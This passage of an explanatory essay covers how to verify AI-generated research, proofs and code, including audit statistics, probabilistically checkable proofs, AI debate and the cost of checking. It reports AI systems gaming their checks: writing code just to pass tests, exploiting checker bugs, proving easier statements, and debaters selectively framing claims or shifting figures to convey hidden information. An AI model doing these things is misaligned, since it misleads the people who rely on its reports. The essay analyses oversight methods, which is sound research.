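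Epoch's November results give a more direct reason for caution. Hong reports that the models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks and preferred their own output to better human work. A judge that struggles to pick out key findings may accept a trivial result, such as GPT-6 Astra's 22%, as the main conclusion. The preference for their own output is a particular problem when the judge and the author are the same model or closely related ones.

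Earlier work supports the same conclusion. Ding and colleagues describe a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell its own correct results from its flawed ones. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares an automated reviewer with a review that also inspects the materials behind each paper, and concludes that the automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation".

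A fallible judge can help if its false-acceptance rate *f* is low enough. Suppose 58% of syntheses are reasonable, as in the Kosmos sample, and a judge accepts 90% of the reasonable ones. If it also accepts half of the unreasonable ones, 71% of the syntheses it accepts are reasonable, a modest gain. If it accepts only a tenth of the unreasonable ones, the share rises to 93%.

Testing a model on syntheses that experts have already graded could show which kind of judge it is, but the Kosmos sample contains only eight unreasonable ones. A judge that accepted one of those eight could have a true *f* anywhere from nearly zero to about a half. If the true *f* were around 10%, measuring it to within six percentage points would take about 100 unreasonable syntheses. At Kosmos's rate, experts would have to grade about 240 syntheses to find that many.

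## What the checked part of an answer says about the rest

Readers of a long report usually check part of it and then have to decide how much to trust the rest. Suppose a conclusion needs 20 statements to be true, each has an 80% chance of being true, and the errors are independent. All 20 are true with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If a reader verifies ten of them, each of the other ten still has an 80% chance of being true, so the probability rises only to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

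### What ten correct statements show about the next ten

That calculation treats the 80% as known. A reader who doesn't know how accurate a source is can learn something about it from the statements that turn out correct.

Suppose the reader at first considers every accuracy *q* from 0 to 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The probability that *n* statements are all correct is then the average of *q*ⁿ over that range, which is 1/(*n* + 1). That gives 1/11 for ten statements, 1/12 for eleven and 1/21 for twenty. After ten randomly chosen statements are checked and found correct, the next one is correct with probability (1/12)/(1/11) = 11/12, or 92%. The next ten are all correct with probability (1/21)/(1/11) = 11/21, or 52%, up from 9% before the check. Pierre-Simon Laplace used this reasoning in the eighteenth century to estimate the chance that the sun will rise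 tomorrow.

The same ten checks can therefore raise confidence in the remaining statements a lot or not at all, depending on what the reader already knew. A reader who has seen thousands of earlier statements from the source, 80% of them correct, should keep their estimate close to 11%.

### Samples that mislead

The inference works only if the checked statements are typical of the unchecked ones, and they may not be if the source picked them. Suppose 10 of the 20 statements are wrong. A random choice of 10 would avoid all the wrong ones once in 184,756 times, but a source that can distinguish correct statements from wrong ones can choose the 10 correct ones every time.

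An accurate source can also mislead by what it selects. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies AI systems that argue before a judge and choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater can shift each figure it reports slightly without reducing its chance of winning, and the information these shifts convey about some other matter adds up over many rounds.

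Readers can bias their own sample by checking whatever is easiest to check. Kosmos's data analyses held up much more often than its syntheses, so ten successful reruns of analyses would be weak evidence that the syntheses are sound. If each synthesis has a 57.9% chance of being sound, the chance that ten independent syntheses are all sound is less than 1 in 200.

Errors can also arise from how statements are combined, even when each statement is correct. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one program reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds and another read the numbers as newton-seconds, which made the effect seem 4.45 times too small. Someone who checked each program's arithmetic separately would have found nothing wrong. In a report, a word may change meaning between two paragraphs, or a conclusion may not follow from the statements before it. It helps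 to write the inference as its own statement, "if these 20 statements are true, so is the conclusion", and check it like the others.

### Why a formal proof is missing

Formal proofs create a less obvious selection problem. Suppose a model writes 100 mathematics papers, of which 80 are correct. It tries to produce a formal proof for each, and succeeds for half of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. Forty percent of the papers have formal proofs, close to the 42% that Leech and colleagues report for OpenAI's 722-paper release. Of the 60 papers without a formal proof, 40 are correct, or 67%. This is below the 80% average because the model tried to formalise every paper and succeeded only with correct ones.

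If nobody has tried to formalise a paper, the lack of a formal proof is no evidence against it, and its probability of being correct stays at 80%. Readers therefore need to know why the proof is missing. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code, but that doesn't show whether anyone tried to formalise them, since a wrong theorem can't have a valid formal proof either way.

The accepted proofs show that the model can do mathematics at this level. But to estimate how many of the other papers are correct, someone would have to referee a random sample of them. Extra material about a few results is a poor substitute. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of OpenAI's proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, and those ten may not be typical.

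### Audits by random sample

Suppose an auditor draws 60 statements at random from a large collection and finds no errors. If 5% of the collection were wrong, the chance that all 60 would be correct is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. So either the error rate is below about 5%, or the auditor got a lucky sample that had less than a 1 in 20 chance of occurring. Statisticians say that the rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, *n* draws without an error put the rate below about 3/*n* with the same confidence.

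Random sampling requires no prior opinion of the source, and a sample of 60 gives about as precise an estimate of the error rate for a million statements as for 10,000. But a 5% error rate means 500 errors in 10,000 statements, and any one of them could undermine a conclusion that depends on every statement. If only one of 1,000 statements is wrong, an auditor has to check 950 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

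Computer scientists face this problem when they run computations on rented machines. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*, a survey article, points out that auditing a small sample assumes that wrong outputs, if there are any, are fairly frequent. In *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations*, Setty, Blumberg and Walfish (2011) note that whoever runs the computation may understand it better than the customer does, and could alter one decisive step without an audit being likely to catch it.

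The 5% figure also depends on how well the auditor checks. If the auditor misses half of the errors in the sample, finding none in 60 draws puts the error rate below about 10%, not 5%. If a statement is too hard to settle, counting it as an error is safer than replacing it with an easier one. With six such statements among the 60, the upper limit rises from 5% to about 19%.

### Checks that can only refute

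Some checks are quick enough to apply to every statement but can only show that something is wrong. Suppose a report gives the time for one full swing of a pendulum as 2π√(*g*/*L*), where *L* is the length in metres and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared. That expression has units of "per second", so it can't be a time. The correct formula for small swings, 2π√(*L*/*g*), has units of seconds, but so does the incorrect √(*L*/*g*), so checking the units would not catch the missing 2π.

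Testing special cases can also reveal errors. If someone claims that the first *n* square numbers add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, the formula gives the right answer for *n* = 1, but for *n* = 2 it gives 3 instead of 5. Readers can also find mistakes without the data by checking whether the reported numbers are consistent. If 28 people each give a whole-number rating, their average can't round to 5.19, because a total of 145 gives 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21.

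A correct statement always passes these checks, so the true-acceptance rate *t* is 1 and a failure is conclusive. A pass is weaker evidence because the false-acceptance rate *f* may be high. If half the formulas in a report are correct, and half of the wrong ones have the right units, passing a units check raises the probability that a formula is correct from 50% to 67%. Combining checks helps most when they catch different mistakes. For example, timing a real pendulum can reveal a missing 2π that a units check would miss.

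### Conclusions that survive a few errors

Spot checks are enough when a conclusion doesn't depend on every statement being right. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that we should accept if most published papers in a field are correct and support it. An AI system, Alice, reports that two thirds of them do. If half or fewer actually do, she must have wrongly listed at least a sixth of all the papers as support, which is at least a quarter of her list. Each paper drawn at random from the list then has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the error. Eleven draws have more than a 95% chance of exposing it, whether the field has 90 papers or 9,000.

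If Alice reports support from 50 papers out of 99, a single false entry can overturn the majority, so a checker who wants to be certain has to read all 50. To be certain of an argument in which every statement has to hold, like the one with 20 statements, a checker also has to check every statement.

Li and colleagues extend the method to arguments with several levels, where each paper rests on further claims. The checker draws a paper, then one of the claims behind it, and continues down to a claim that a person can judge directly. Suppose there are three levels, the checker draws from 99 claims at each, and each draw has a one-in-four chance of leading toward a false claim. One descent then has a 1/64 chance of finding a false claim, and about 190 descents have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checking the entire bottom level would require judging 970,299 claims.

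People can sometimes make a fragile conclusion more reliable. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest asking a human judge the same question in different words, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless mistakes, but not against a misunderstanding that all the judges share.

### Proofs that a checker can sample

A formal proof is fragile because one invalid step among millions may mean the theorem is false. But the proof can be rewritten to spread every error across the whole text, so that a checker needs to look at only a few random places.

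One wrong number in a short list can make almost every entry wrong in a longer list computed from it. The numbers 1, 3, 7 are the values of *x*² + *x* + 1 at *x* = 0, 1 and 2, and the formula continues the list with 13, 21 and 31. If someone changes the 7 to an 8, the quadratic that fits the new list continues it with 16, 27 and 41. Two different quadratics agree in at most two places, so if both lists run to 1,000 entries, at least 998 differ.

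The author encodes the steps of the proof in long lists of this kind. The checker has no correct list to compare them with, so it tests at random places whether the entries satisfy equations that express the rules of logic. It also has to test whether the entries come from a suitable formula, since a dishonest author could write down anything.

Babai, Fortnow and colleagues developed an early version of this method in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991). They had in mind proofs too long for one person to check, such as that of the classification of finite simple groups, which then ran to an estimated 15,000 pages. The proof's author has to encode the statement of the theorem, with all its definitions, as well as the proof. Otherwise, a checker who samples only a few places could accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem.

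The *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proof") followed soon afterwards and established that any formal proof can be written so that a checker reads only a fixed number of places, however long the proof is. According to *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*, one test needs to read only three randomly chosen bits of the proof. One test can miss an error, but as with Freivalds's check on matrix multiplication, repeating it with fresh random choices soon makes a miss very unlikely, and twenty tests read only 60 bits.

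In an *interactive proof*, the checker questions the prover instead of reading a finished text. The test with secretly shuffled networks that Blum and Kannan used works this way. The survey compares the method to a lawyer's questioning, in which each answer limits what the witness can say next, until a lying witness has no consistent answer left. The prover must not know the questions in advance, because it could then prepare answers to fit them. Some systems therefore make the prover commit to the whole encoded proof before learning which places the checker will read. An auditor of an ordinary report can take the same precaution by drawing the sample only after the text is final.

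Producing such proofs takes much more work than checking them. In the prototype that Setty and colleagues built in 2011, proving the product of two 200 × 200 matrices took about 2,400 times as much work as the multiplication itself. Later systems are much more practical, and Chen and colleagues describe some as already in wide use.

A formal proof can be encoded so that checking a few random places is likely to reveal an error, because exact rules determine whether each step is valid and those rules can be turned into equations. Ordinary prose can't be encoded this way. Encoding the letters of an essay lets random checks catch copying mistakes, but not false sentences. No one has written down exact rules for whether a study supports a claim about heart disease, so people have to judge that. A mistaken judgement affects only the sentence where it occurs, so checking other sentences can miss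 it.

### What debate borrows

Researchers in AI safety have tried to get some of the same benefit for questions that need human judgement. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who wins. The hope is that, because each system looks for the other's weakest point, the judge can decide from the one line of argument they choose when there is no time to hear all the others.

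One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, two more than the true number. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of her figures must be wrong if they add up to 78,500. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one, and she has to do the same for that half. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether that number is prime.

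Irving and colleagues show that debates with perfect play can settle every question in PSPACE, a class of problems that computers can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly only after an enormous amount of time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to read very few bits of the transcript, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

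Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a simple program that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six unselected pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two agents argued for different digits and chose the pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. So a selected sample can be better than an unselected one if someone with an interest in exposing the error helps to select it. But neither agent could forge a pixel, and Irving and colleagues note that a debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody reveals the coin.

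The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which it describes as an empirical question. Chen and colleagues list further assumptions that may be unrealistic: that the two models have equal abilities, that training gives them the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful. Two copies of one model would have equal abilities, but they might share a false belief, and then neither would challenge it.

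Even an honest and capable opponent can fail. Bob could refute Alice's count because he could work out which half was wrong. In an *obfuscated argument*, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into pieces so hard that the opponent can't find the flaw, despite knowing there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments arose on their own in earlier experiments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an outline of how a developer might argue that a system is safe, has to assume that the debate method avoids them.

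Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that Bob only estimate how likely each piece is to be true. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is too high or too low, which she can't reliably do if she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Three of the current authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an early preprint.

Li and colleagues use a simpler rule. Bob wins if Alice's argument is too fragile, as when it rests on a majority of 50 papers out of 99. Otherwise, Bob picks a claim at random, with suitable odds, and doesn't need to know which claim is false. Both methods reject some correct arguments because they are fragile. This is reasonable when each step depends on a person's rough judgement, but it rules out long chains of reasoning in which every step has to be correct. Li and colleagues also prove that no debate method can do substantially better on a fragile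 argument if it can only ask people for verdicts. Classical interactive proofs avoid this limit by using the inner structure of the computation, but nobody has a comparable description of human judgement.

### Marking what nobody checked

For whatever remains unchecked, the reader relies on the source again, and the source's base rate *p* matters as much as it did before any checking. A report can make this visible by noting beside each part what kind of check it had. For example, an AI-written report on why trout are disappearing from a river might carry these notes:

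| Part of the report | Note |
|---|---|
| The water warmed by 1.2 °C in 20 years | A second person recalculated this from the raw data |
| 400 statements about earlier studies | An auditor drew 60 at random from the final text and found no errors |
| A formula for the loss of oxygen | Units and two special cases only |
| Warmer water caused the decline | Not checked |

The notes should also record who chose the sample and how many statements the auditor could not settle. Even if the auditor finds no errors in a sample of 60, about 18 of the 400 statements about earlier studies could be wrong, so the report should indicate whether its conclusion would still hold with that many errors. Calling the whole report "verified" would be misleading, because nobody has checked the claim about the cause, which is the one most readers want.

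## When checking is cheap enough

A procedure can produce correct answers and still not be worth using. If only one candidate in 100 is right, the user also has to generate and check the other 99, and deal with the damage from any wrong answers that get through.

### The price of one correct answer

Let *g* be the cost of generating a candidate, *c* the cost of checking it, and *L* the loss from accepting a wrong one. Each candidate costs *g* + *c*. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, which adds an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*fL*. It is correct and passes with probability *pt*, so one correct accepted answer takes 1/(*pt*) candidates on average and costs

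(*g* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*fL*) / (*pt*)

Suppose generating a candidate costs $1, checking it costs $4, and accepting a wrong one costs $1,000. Suppose also that 1% of candidates are correct (*p* = 0.01), and that the checker accepts 90% of correct candidates (*t* = 0.9) and 0.1% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.001). Each candidate then costs $5 plus an expected loss of $0.99. Getting one correct accepted answer takes about 111 candidates on average, for a total of about $666. If each check costs $200 instead of $4, the total is about $22,400.

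Checking is cheap enough when the cost per correct answer is lower than it would be with another method. A specialist who charges $5,000 per answer, is right 95% of the time, and works unchecked costs about $5,300 per correct answer (the formula with *c* = 0 and *t* = *f* = 1). The generator is the better choice as long as each check costs less than about $46.

Higher stakes can reverse this. If a wrong answer costs $1 million, the generator with the $4 check costs about $111,000 per correct answer and the specialist about $58,000. The check accepts only one wrong candidate in 1,000, but the generator produces so many that one is accepted for every nine correct answers. The specialist makes one mistake for every 19 correct answers. If the check were sound, it would accept no wrong answers, and *L* would not affect the generator's cost.

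It can also be worth spending more on each check to make it more reliable. Avestimehr and colleagues assume that *f* falls as each check uses more computing. Suppose that doubling the spending halves *f*, so that *f* = 0.004/*c* in this example. The best amount to spend per check then rises tenfold, from about $2 to about $20, when *L* rises a hundredfold, from $1,000 to $100,000.

### A cheap first filter

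A cheap filter can reduce the number of candidates that need an expensive check. Suppose 1% of candidates are correct, and a $1 filter keeps 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that its errors are independent of those made by the $200 check. Only about 109 of every 1,000 candidates then go on to the $200 check.

| Procedure | Cost per candidate, including expected loss | Correct answers per 1,000 candidates | Cost per correct answer |
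|---|---|---|---|
| $4 check | $5.99 | 9 | $666 |
| $200 check | $201.99 | 9 | $22,400 |
| $1 filter, then $200 check | $23.80 | 8.6 | $2,800 |

The filter rejects some correct answers, which hardly matters if the generator can easily produce more. Even a filter that rejected half the correct answers would lower the cost to about $5,100. But losing a correct answer matters a great deal if it is a proof that the generator produced once and may never produce again.

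For this reason, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, limit the share of correct solutions that a filter may reject, then try to reject as many wrong ones as possible. Their filter, OSVERIFY, divides a solution into smaller and smaller parts and has a model look for possible errors in each. A separate step judges each alleged error separately, deciding whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution, on the premise that judging a specific alleged error is easier than finding one.

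On research-level mathematics problems, having one model vote repeatedly on whole solutions rejected 36% of the wrong ones while losing at most 5% of the correct ones. OSVERIFY, which uses the same model with extra training for its second step, rejected 62% under the same limit. If one solution in 100 were correct, experts would read about 68 solutions for each correct one after the voting filter, and about 40 after OSVERIFY. That is a useful reduction, but experts would still spend nearly all their time on wrong solutions. The 5% limit applies to problems with known answers, and on a new kind of problem the filter could lose more of the correct solutions.

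### Making an answer checkable

A check may be easy to run even when it takes a lot of work to put the answer into a form that can be checked. The factors of RSA-896 need no preparation, but Lean can't check a proof on paper until someone has written out every step, including those that mathematicians skip as obvious.

Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. A dozen referees worked on it for years and ended up 99% certain it was right. Formalising it then took about 20 work-years, by Hales's estimate. At $100,000 a work-year, removing the remaining doubt of about 1% would have cost about $2 million.

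Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and a reviewer found a serious gap two months later. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts that Wiles spent a year trying to repair it, and the corrected proof appeared in May 1995. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard later received a five-year grant to formalise the theorem. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line formal proof in 11 days, producing about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, that output would cost about $150,000, not counting the text the agents read.

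The 11 days don't include all of the work. Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the successful run built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from human-led projects. The agents also checked one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones.

A long AI-written proof shifts some of the work to whoever runs the check. For the Fermat code, Buzzard had to borrow a machine with about 30 times the memory of a 16 GB laptop. Pruning the proof can help. Hales describes how the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions in March 2026 and later cut it from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

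Smaller theorems already cost much less to formalise. Anthropic's researchers had Claude formalise Vinogradov's theorem (every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days, using three consumer subscriptions.

Some of the work of preparing a check can be reused for many answers. A scorer that costs $10,000 to write adds only $10 to the cost of each answer if it is used on 1,000 of them. The work put into Mathlib is spread over many uses in the same way. Hales mentions a project to translate all known mathematics into formal code. Its founder talks of a trillion lines. At con-leche's speed on Mathlib, checking that much code would take one eight-thread machine about 15 months, or a hundred machines less than a week, provided each piece fits in memory. People would need far longer to judge whether the statements mean what they should.

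### The eight cases compared

| Case | What the check tests | False acceptances | Coverage | Cost of a check | Can the generator adapt to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors of RSA-896 | The product of two numbers | None | The factors, but not the method or its cost | A millionth of a second | No |
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | The score of a construction | None with exact scorers, many with loose ones | The construction, but not whether a better one exists | A little computing | Yes, by exploiting rounding and gaps |
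| False Collatz disproof | Each step of a formal proof | One, through bugs in two checkers | The whole formal proof | A little computing | Yes, by using bugs in the checkers' code |
| Riemann hypothesis | Each step of 17 million lines | None known | The formal theorems, but not the reasons they hold | 3 to 28 minutes on a large computer | Only by fooling several checkers at once |
| OpenAI's 722 papers | Formal proofs, where they exist | In about one in eight, the code omits the main theorem | Less than half of the papers | Computing, plus an expert to compare statements | Yes, by proving an easier statement |
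| AI-written software | Behaviour in tests, or a proved specification | Common with tests, rare with proofs | The tested inputs, or every input for one property | Low for tests, high for preparing a proof | Yes, by writing code for the tests |
| Proteins and materials | A laboratory measurement | Common enough to require controls | Binding or composition, but not usefulness | Materials and laboratory time for each sample | Only if results guide later designs |
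| Research reports | Individual statements | Unknown, and probably common with AI judges | The statements that someone checks | A lot of expert time | Yes, by making weak claims sound plausible |

Ding and colleagues rank checks in a broadly similar order, with formal verifiers at the top, then program tests and physical experiments, and a model's own opinion at the bottom. But this ranks checks by strictness and leaves out how much of a work each one covers. The Lean check of OpenAI's paper 194, for example, is as strict as any, but it covers only Corollary 5.4.

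The last column matters because the cost formula treats *f* as fixed. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) holds that a good checker must be sound, cheap and robust against a generator trained to fool it, and that only formal settings, such as proof checking and running programs, have such checkers. That seems too strong even for formal settings, given the bug in Lean's kernel and the models that write code just to pass the tests. For other settings, the paper cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers optimised against a fixed AI judge. The judge's scores kept rising, while the real quality of the answers peaked and then fell. If a generator adapted to its checker and raised *f* from 0.001 to 0.05, the $666 answer would cost about $6,100.

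### Wei's prediction about easily checked tasks

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei, an AI researcher, argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five conditions help:

- People agree on what a good answer is.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result closely tracks the quality of the answer.
- The check can rank answers as well as pass or fail them.

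Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem that meets all five within a few years.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved most of them. But Wei notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would be unlikely to become popular, so benchmarks provide little evidence about hard-to-check tasks. The results of 2026 are a better comparison. In the same month, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and no model met the full standard on any of Epoch's research tasks.

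The word "solvable" makes the prediction hard to refute, since anyone can call an unsolved problem unsolvable. RSA-2048 is as easy to check as RSA-896, but nobody has published its factors. Factoring does fail the last condition, because a near miss scores the same as any other wrong answer. A long proof can meet that condition if it is split into parts. In the Fermat project, the agents split the theorem into 29,511 smaller ones that Lean could check separately, so they could measure their progress.

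Wei also underestimates how hard some checks are. One of the essay's examples is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build but supposedly takes any layperson little time to verify. A layperson can see that the photos load, but probably won't notice a bug that lets any user delete someone else's photos.

### When checking is as hard as generating

Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers requires adding them again. Wei gives this as an example of a task that takes as long to check as to solve, and adds that some tasks take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years, even though it can be proposed in a sentence.

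Some critics think checking seems easier than generating mainly because people have in mind problems that are easy to check. Anyone with a computer can quickly multiply two large primes, but someone who receives only the product has to factor it, or do something about as hard, to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. However, the person who made the number can send the factors too. More generally, people who ask for an answer can require a certificate, such as the factors, and reject any answer that comes without one.

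This reply works well for proofs and factors, but less well for claims that something is absent, such as that a program has no security flaws or that a plan has no harmful side effects. A formal proof can rule out the flaws that someone thought to specify, but writing a complete specification may be as hard as writing the program. An attacker needs to hide only one flaw, while the checker has to look everywhere. Confirming a flaw is usually easy once someone points it out, which is why OSVERIFY works. But finding no flaws is weak evidence that there are none unless the search was thorough.

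Experiments on whether models find checking easier than solving are less conclusive than they look. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models check their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The share of steps they judged accurately was consistently higher than the share they had got right. But a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures. For example, if 80% of its steps were right, 80% of its judgments would be too. The result therefore shows only that the models did better than approving everything, which is a low standard.

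Checking may have no advantage over generating for plain facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a study that found no gap between the two when an older model, Qwen-2, answered factual questions. This makes sense because a model that doesn't know who won an obscure election can't recognise the right name either. It has to look the answer up, and the check then depends on the source.

### Whether checking now limits science

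Many people think checking has become the main limit on scientific progress. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, warn that a flood of hypotheses could hinder science unless verification keeps up. One of them, Cory-Wright, writes in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* that generating ideas is "no longer the primary constraint". Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), using Popper's terms, describes conjectures as cheap and refutations as "costly and slow". Automated laboratories could speed up checking, but they suit only some fields, and cells still take time to grow.

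People have produced wrong answers in large numbers before. After a large prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem was announced in 1908, people produced 621 incorrect proofs in the first year.

The cost formula supports part of the claim. A laboratory with $1 million can process 4,975 candidates if each costs $1 to generate and $200 to check. Free generation would raise that number to 5,000, while halving the cost of a check instead would raise it to about 9,900. But doubling *p* would also double the number of correct answers, so a better generator can help when checking is limited.

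*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) doubts that better models will be enough, because people can still submit work from unreliable ones. This is a serious problem for journals, which receive papers from anyone, but less so for a laboratory that chooses its own generator.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models what happens when reviewers have a fixed amount of time. Suppose software can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest. The checked share is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the number of candidates doubles, software still does 20% of the checking, but people have time for only a quarter of the rest, so the checked share falls to 40%.

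*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that organisations under pressure to automate will use unchecked output rather than wait. This can be tempting even when it is wasteful. In the first example, the formula gives a cost of about $99,000 per correct answer when everything is accepted unchecked, nearly all of it from errors, compared with $22,400 with the $200 check. But a company whose customers bear the losses pays only the $1 for each candidate, or $100 per correct answer.

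### When later work builds on errors

The loss *L* is hard to estimate if other people or models build on a wrong answer. If each accepted error leads to an average of half a further error, the total number of errors is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which doubles the loss. If each error leads to an average of one or more others, the total grows without limit.

The retraining in the NOVA model of Avestimehr and colleagues can spread errors in this way. In one version, each round multiplies the probability of an accepted answer relative to one the system hasn't found yet. If the factor is 2, after ten rounds an accepted error has gained a 1,024-fold advantage over an undiscovered correct answer, which may never appear. Pulling the generator back towards a fixed starting model in every round can limit this, but the errors already stored remain. NOVA is pessimistic in assuming that nobody ever withdraws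 an error, whereas OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day.

NOVA also gives a limit on how many false acceptances such a system can afford. To keep the share of errors among newly accepted answers below *e*, the checker needs

*f* ≤ *ept* / ((1 − *e*)(1 − *p*))

where *p* now counts only correct answers that are also new. For small *p*, the limit shrinks in proportion to *p*, which is why the contamination trap closes as easy discoveries run out. If a laboratory kept using the $4 check with *f* = 0.001 after *p* had fallen from 0.01 to 0.0001, each new correct answer would cost about $67,000 instead of $666, and about eleven in twelve newly accepted answers would be wrong.
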